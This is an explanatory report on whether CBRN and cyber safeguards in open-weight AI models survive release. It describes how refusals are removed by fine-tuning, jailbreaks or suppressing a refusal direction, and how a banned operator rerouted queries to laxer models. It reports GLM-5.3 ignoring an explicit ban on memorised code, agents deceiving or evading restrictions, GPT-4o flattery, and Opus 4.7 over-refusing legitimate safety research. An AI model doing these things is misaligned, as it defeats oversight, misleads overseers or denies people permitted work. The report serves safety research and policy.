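# Safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse in open-weight AI models, and whether they survive release

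## What are these safeguards, and what changes when the weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change it. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released models this way. Most such models come with safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop a model giving dangerous help. The most serious cases concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI agents that evade human control. A company can keep enforcing its safeguards while it runs a model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, some of the safeguards are released with the model, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove them.

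### Weights, training and release

Today's leading models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by many connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, a program shows the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger one has about 117 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of processing time on high-end chips to train, yet it fits in a file of about 65 gigabytes. The smaller one can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

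The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months and picks up broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a smaller set of data, to make it better at some task or better behaved. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is part of this later stage. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while the report cites a fine-tuning run that reportedly cost about $10,000. So a person who downloads the weights gets the results of pretraining for free and can often afford to redo the fine-tuning.

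People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that lets people use and change it more or less freely. Most developers of open-weight models keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. With closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares an open model to a helper you take home and a closed one to a helper whose dealings with you are controlled by a company.

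The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that people can run an open-weight model on their own hardware or use an inference provider, a company that runs models in the cloud for others. The provider can add its own safeguards, but nobody has to use that provider.

### What the safeguards are meant to prevent

Developers have converged on a short list of dangers. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic assesses its frontier models for cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, among other things. Dangers are on the list partly because their worst outcomes would be so bad, and partly because a lack of knowledge or skill has helped prevent them.

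Developers discuss biological misuse most. Making a biological weapon requires both published facts and practical skills normally learned in a laboratory, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Models now supply some of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Safeguards are meant to keep would-be attackers from getting this help. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what the person could do without it.

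Skill and labour make up more of the barrier to a cyberattack than to a biological one, since the attacker has no pathogen to acquire or grow. Cyber safeguards are meant to stop a model from writing malicious software or breaking into a network for someone, but defenders need nearly the same help. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in 2026, the company's investigators found that safeguards on leading closed models blocked their work because it looked like an attack. They used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported.

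Autonomy risk differs from misuse because the danger comes from the model itself, which might evade human control when acting as an agent, for example by resisting shutdown. Safeguards include training the model against such behaviour, limiting what it can access, and having a human approve its actions. It is less clear that publishing weights makes this danger worse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights.

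Developers adopted some of these safeguards as a precaution. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each switched on stricter protections for new models because they could no longer rule out that the models had crossed the company's own threshold for help with weapons. Neither had definitive evidence that its models had done so.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The most basic safeguard is to keep the model from learning hazardous material. In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes that material before training starts. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models, reusing CBRN filters it had built for an earlier model. A related technique, unlearning, tries to remove capabilities or knowledge from a trained model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry document, calls such methods "capability limitation". Tse and colleagues prefer filtering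 to later fixes because, they argue, nobody can reactivate a capability the model never acquired.

Refusal training changes how the model responds without removing its knowledge. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and further training makes the approved responses more likely, such as refusing a request for help making a nerve agent. The developer may also attack the model with trick prompts and train it to resist them. Refusals and missing knowledge are both model-level safeguards, meaning that they are part of the weights and are included in every copy.

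The rest are system-level safeguards, which a host runs around the model. Filters scan users' prompts and the model's answers. Staff and software monitor for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and the host can ask customers to prove their identity or ban them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That total covers policy violations of every kind, so it doesn't measure weapons-related misuse, but it does show how heavily hosts rely on bans.

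### One request, two routes

Suppose a user asks a hosted model for help in making a virus spread more easily. The host may know something about who holds the account and where they are. An input filter checks the request and may block it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it, as it was trained to do. If the model does answer, the answer may still be poor because the developer kept the relevant papers out of the training data. An output filter then checks the answer before the user sees it. If the host keeps records, its staff can review the attempt alongside the account's other requests, ban the user, alert the authorities and tighten the filter against later attempts.

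The same user now downloads an open-weight model and types the same words on a computer at home. There is no account to ban, and no filter runs unless the user installs one. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and these help honest users avoid accidents. But anyone who has the weights can trivially switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

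The refusals and the gaps in knowledge come with the file, so an unmodified copy may well decline a dangerous request, but nobody else learns that it declined. The user can rephrase the request repeatedly or alter the weights until the refusals stop, which usually takes little effort. It is even easier to find a derivative model, a copy that someone else has already altered and published. Missing knowledge is harder to restore. Even so, Tse and colleagues warn that a model can work with dangerous material it never learned if the user supplies the documents or connects it to a search tool.

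### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served to ChatGPT users, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have stopped offering it and published a corrected version, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies already on other people's machines. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which deters casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere.

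OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release. A developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. A usage policy can still forbid weapons work, but the developer has no account to close when someone ignores it.

Users can also change published weights, which customers of a hosted model mostly cannot do. Researchers call a change to a model's weights or internal activity tampering if it weakens the model's safeguards. Tampering can be accidental, since fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much tampering it withstands before the blocked behaviour or capability returns.

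Size offers some protection, because running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes expertise and costly hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they add that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without modifying anything themselves.

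### What a host can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the best public illustration of monitoring. It includes five cases in which accounts used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic knew of no company that had published such evidence before.

In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about adapting bird flu to mammals with Claude over several weeks. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined that work to its weakest ones, and the company judged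 that the researcher gained little beyond clerical help and some assistance with planning. Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, went largely unblocked. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, but these projects were novel research that could equally have led to medicines.

These cases are weaker evidence of weapons programmes than they may seem. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. Anthropic also has a stake in the debate, since it sells access to hosted models and did not sign a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies defended open weights. But the disclosure is hard to dispute on the narrow point about visibility. Anthropic could read these exchanges because they passed through its service.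 If the same scientists had run a downloaded model in their own laboratory, its developer could not have read the exchanges.

Detecting misuse did not always stop it. The operator of the research platform returned within days of the ban and rewrote the service to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. In a separate case, a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

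### Three questions that people run together

People can draw the wrong conclusions about open-weight safeguards when they conflate three questions: whether the safeguard works as released, whether it survives tampering, and whether its failure would raise the risk of real harm.

No developer, open or closed, can say confidently that its safeguards work as shipped. Users can get hosted models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse by phrasing them cleverly, a practice known as jailbreaking. Posing the request as a poem has worked, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Hosting therefore does not make a model safe, but it gives the host a chance to notice the attempts and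 respond.

Safeguards on open-weight models withstand tampering distinctly less well than those on closed models. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, explained in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that a RAND team had tested several open-weight models and found their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. Guerra added that closed models can be tampered with too. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and researchers have also weakened safeguards this way.

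A model stripped of its safeguards is not necessarily a serious danger. Guerra describes information as one small step in a long process, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test, weaponise and release the agent. A model that contains little information useful to an attacker does not become much more dangerous when it stops refusing requests. The danger also depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of the models and information people already have. Marginal risk may be close to zero if an equally capable model has been free to download for months.

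The evidence on this last question is thin. One study found that models without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on harmless stand-ins for weapons tasks. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they used small samples and models that are now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews this work, also notes that judging releases one at a time by marginal risk can miss a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

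## How capable are today's open-weight models in these areas, and what do they refuse?

How dangerous a model is without its safeguards depends on how much help it can give. The most careful published measurements for open-weight models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In mid-2026 they found that the best open models were roughly as capable at cyberattacks as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier. The open models rarely refused such work unless the request was openly malicious. The evidence on biology is patchier and harder to interpret, and there is almost no public evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons.

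### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and tested the model on its own servers, as any outside user with enough hardware could. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The model was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability.

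Much of the cyber result comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to attack a machine. The benchmark covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the strongest exploit it can. Testers give credit for 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, reached 57.2%. On a separate set of hard hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

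CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards off to measure the most they could do. An ordinary GPT-5.5 customer would face those filters, whereas someone running GLM-5.2 at home faces none. For an attacker without special access, the practical gap between the closed and open-weight models is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks that CAISI wrote, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks to carry out as an agent, using tools and working through many steps by itself. Testers allowed up to 300 messages per task.

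CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber offence when the user states no malicious aim, and an attacker has no reason to state one. This is hard to fix because much offensive work looks like defence or ordinary coding.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI's graders scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong. The US models ran with their filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own machine. This fairly compares what users would encounter, but it can't separate the effect of weaker refusal training at Z.ai from that of the missing filters.

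All these refusal results are a lower bound on misuse, as CAISI itself says, because the testers relied on prompts and did not test a copy of a model with its refusals removed. RAND's tampering tests had already shown how cheaply people can make such a copy.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and said it would release the weights by July 27. In the meantime, the two institutes tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in this comparison.

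Kimi K3 earned its 32% entirely from partial credit. On none of the 41 flaws did it reach the top milestone, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target machine. The most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20. An exploit that stops halfway is much less useful to an attacker, so Kimi K3 was further from the frontier on this task than the percentages imply.

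The institutes also tested Kimi K3 in a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so these averages are only a rough guide.

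Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of its 10 attempts, while the best closed models had done so in 6 or 7 out of 10. UK AISI and CAISI took the single success as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They limited the claim to such networks. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. Still, one success in ten attempts may be enough for a criminal who can run the model again.

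Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Similarly, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from earlier in the year, occasionally refused a cyber task in AISI's tests but usually complied when testers tried again.

### How to measure a lag in months

A statement such as "open models are six months behind" requires converting test scores into time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this by giving open and closed models the same tests, finding the earlier closed model whose results the open model matches, and counting the months between the two release dates.

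The first tests used 70 narrow tasks, each of which calls for a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. They range from tasks suited to someone with a technical background and little cyber experience to tasks suited to a specialist with at least ten years in the field. Every model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than it. These results are the basis for the estimate that open models lag by four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

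AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls partway through an attack. The model may not know how to do the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan.

CAISI's method is more elaborate. It borrows item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams, and estimates two things at once: an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The probability that a model solves a task is

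p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then plots ability against release date. On its charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger than one with a 50% chance would succeed about 91% of the time. An open model's lag is the time between US models reaching its level of ability and its own release.

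This method can compare models that have not all taken the same tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Kimi K3's estimate is also less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

Estimates of how far a model lags depend at least as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of method. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. In a May evaluation, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, but AISI later put the same model five months behind on narrow cyber tasks. No single figure applies to every kind of danger, and AISI warns against applying its cyber estimate to other fields.

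The difference in ability can also grow even if open models stay the same number of months behind. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the frontier models could. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out well above that trend. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all predate that jump, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat it.

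Open models are much cheaper for their ability. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many more attempts with an open model may make up for some of its lower skill.

### Open models since August

GLM-5.3 partly repeated the April jump. Z.ai launched it on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, that every gain came from training after the main run, and that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai's own ExploitBench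 score for GLM-5.3 is more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
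| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in My Big Plunge |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |

The testers set up the benchmark differently, so small differences in the table mean little, but the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is large. More training on the same base model brought out far more capability within two months, so the July assessment of GLM-5.2 did not measure the most that base model could do. Most people lack the staff and computing power that Z.ai has for such training, but a test on release day still does not set an upper limit on what a model can be trained to do.

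Outside tests broadly support Z.ai's claims. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench and counted only complete exploits, GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Mythos Preview came out in April, so the similar results also suggest a lag of about four months. With human researchers guiding it, GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit.

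GLM-5.3's safeguards did not keep pace with its capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the contrast. But Irregular, a security research firm, also saw no refusals when it ran the released model through 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three of the attacks at least once.

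Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had completed any scenario in this suite. Closed models began completing scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in the summer. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of cybersecurity than with reliability over a long operation, especially after something goes wrong. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though they weren't identical to those used to test GLM-5.3.

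When Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorised played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory to get the right answer, even after the testers explicitly forbade this. Scores on well-known software may therefore overstate a model's skill at finding new flaws. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so the comparison between open and closed models may be less distorted than the scores themselves.

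The broken instruction is also modestly relevant to autonomy risk, because a model that ignores an explicit restriction in a test might ignore others in use. The Straits Times notes that Reuters counted at least 20 studies that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of those agents had escaped their operators' control.

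Open models look even closer to the frontier in some commercial tests. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder network, where the attacker had to get through one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

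In November, the Israeli firm A Security reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had beaten all five closed models in its test. The models looked for flaws planted in web applications that the firm had built for the test, so they could not rely on memorized answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws in every run, and that GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. However, the models worked inside A Security's own four-agent system, which supplied much of the structure that a model attacking alone would have to provide itself.

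OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the closed models in that test, failed every run on a newer AISI range called Zero Energy, which imitates a well-secured company and has no planted route for the attacker. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. Automated security software was running this time, but again no person or AI responded to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them could match this result in the first half of 2027.

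The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. They favour DeepSeek for its low cost and weak cyber safeguards. According to The Business Times' *Deepseek 'AI of choice' for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*, the researchers had not yet seen an incident involving Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for these groups to run. TeamT5 can't always tell which model a group used, and the rise in attacks may have causes other than AI. Still, its account suggests that experienced attackers benefit considerably from models well short of the frontier.

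### Biology

Biology testers have no equivalent of a cyber range. They can't ask a model to make a pathogen and see whether it works, so they measure what the model knows, whether it will answer, and how well it does on harmless substitute tasks.

The best open models are close to the best closed ones on general scientific knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. GPQA Diamond doesn't separate the models very well, because nearly all of them score above 90%. On FrontierScience, a harder set from OpenAI, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and three closed models scored between 79% and 83%. The gap is much narrower than in exploit development, but neither benchmark includes questions about weapons.

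*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) examined an earlier Moonshot model that the company had released without a safety evaluation of its own. In its tests, the model's ability on dual-use tasks, which have both harmful and legitimate uses, was similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused significantly fewer requests related to CBRN weapons and explosives.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, similarly placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in the evaluation. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

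This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests and some sensitive biology questions. The most likely explanation is wording, since CAISI's 30 cyber requests stated a harmful purpose, while a dual-use task can read like ordinary research. The Opus 4.7 result also shows that strict refusals can block legitimate work, since they kept SaferAI from completing its safety research.

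A model can also help by operating biological tools, which are specialised programs for work such as designing or analysing proteins. These tools normally take expertise to run. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested whether seven AI agents could choose suitable tools and operate them. The agents managed the initial steps, which could lower the expertise that a malicious user needs. But choosing and starting a tool falls far short of designing something dangerous with it, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing agents on design next.

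### From benchmarks to the laboratory

Researchers have measured uplift directly by giving some people access to AI models and others only the internet, and people with AI do far better on tasks that don't involve lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them across eight sets of biology tasks. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices evidently lost some of the benefit by asking poor questions or doubting good answers.

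The gains are smaller when people have to do physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Most people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small harm to a large benefit. A 10-person trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) also suggested a benefit but could not establish one.

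The participants struggled partly because they lacked basic laboratory skills and partly because they could not tell when a model was wrong. Benchmark scores don't measure either problem. Their difficulty is the best evidence for the view that today's open models, even without safeguards, would not turn an untrained person into a competent maker of biological weapons.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. It used models from mid-2025, and the best open models are now probably stronger, since GLM-5.2 was already level overall with a closed model from December 2025. The trial also studied novices, who may be the wrong people to study. In a trial for Anthropic's system card on Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with doctoral-level training drew up plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet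 scored 0.37, although graders judged none of the plans fully viable. People with laboratory experience can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. An open model without safeguards would probably help this group most, but nobody appears to have published a trial of how much AI helps them in an actual laboratory.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is little public evidence outside biology and cyber. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 covered cyber and biology, as do SaferAI's published findings, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber. The Kimi K2.5 evaluation did include CBRN requests, but a refusal rate is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a radiological or nuclear device. Science benchmarks such as GPQA include many physics and chemistry questions, but a high score shows general competence at university level,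 not that a model has the knowledge governments keep secret or could help anyone obtain the materials.

Developers have not filled the gap in public evidence. Z.ai published no results of its own on cyber ability or safeguards for GLM-5.2. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, notes that public leaderboards rank new models by performance within hours, while developers run safety tests privately, against their own standards, and need not publish them. More testing may not produce more public evidence, because an executive order of June 2, 2026 directs US agencies to develop their own classified benchmarking process for AI models.

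## Why does refusal training fail to survive changes to the weights?

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline but leaves nearly all of its knowledge in place. It changes the weights much less than pretraining does, so a little further training can undo it and leave the model about as capable as before. The refusals CAISI recorded in its unmodified copy of GLM-5.2 are therefore weak evidence of what a modified copy would do. Refusals still stop some people, mainly those who never try to change the weights, but getting around them is taking less skill.

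### What refusal training changes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the request and on what it has written so far. If x is the request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of an answer, the probability of the whole answer is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

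During pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. After processing thousands of chemistry papers, it gives high probability to correct continuations of a sentence about chemistry, and its knowledge of chemistry largely consists of this. Refusal training then makes the model more likely to decline dangerous requests and less likely to comply. It acts on what the model writes, and nothing in the process checks whether the knowledge needed to comply is gone. Developers also want to keep most of that knowledge, because students and vaccine researchers need the same chemistry and biology.

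Experiments support the idea that fine-tuning mostly covers up what a model can do. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models on artificial tasks so they could inspect how the models solved them, then fine-tuned the models until an ability seemed to disappear. The mechanism behind the ability was usually still there, under a thin layer of changes they called a wrapper, and a few steps of further training on a relevant task brought the ability back. Their models were far simpler than a modern chatbot, but the behaviour of chatbots is consistent with these results.

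### The experiments of 2023

Several groups showed in 2023 that refusal training can be reversed with little data or computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which surveys this work, reports that Yang and colleagues reversed it with roughly a hundred training examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. Their altered model refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two sets of tests and did about as well as the original on general ability.

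Zhan and colleagues did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. A company that runs such a service can at least inspect a customer's training data and test the resulting model.

People can also weaken refusals without meaning to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned chat models on ordinary datasets of harmless instructions and answers, the kind a business might use to make a model more helpful. The share of harmful test requests that the models fulfilled rose from under 1% to about 16% for a small Llama 2 model, and from about 5% to more than 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

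A likely reason is that nearly every example in such a collection shows a model doing what the user asked. Training on it makes compliance more likely in general, and neural networks tend to lose behaviour that later training doesn't include. A hospital that adapts an open model to summarise patient records could weaken its refusals without knowing unless it tests them again. The damage is usually partial, though. The small Llama model still turned down most of the harmful requests, whereas Lermen and colleagues' model, whose refusals were deliberately removed, turned down almost none.

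### Where the refusal sits

One explanation for why so little training has such a large effect is that refusal training mostly shapes the first words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the token probabilities of refusal-trained models with those of the pretrained models they came from. These probabilities, which are the factors in the formula above, differed most for the first few tokens and much less after that.

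Refusal training can work in ordinary use by teaching a model only how to begin a refusal, because an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that even models with no refusal training mostly went on to refuse when given a refusal's opening words. A model that has learned only the opening can therefore score well on tests, but its training does much less to make it stop once a harmful answer is under way. The researchers also found that later fine-tuning changes the first few tokens most, which is where the refusal is.

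Other researchers have looked at the model's internal activity, the numbers its processing units pass to one another as it handles a request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that in each of 13 open chat models, one pattern of activity largely determined whether the model refused. When they suppressed the pattern, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The models' other abilities hardly changed. Being able to switch refusal both on and off is stronger evidence that the pattern controls refusal than a correlation would be.

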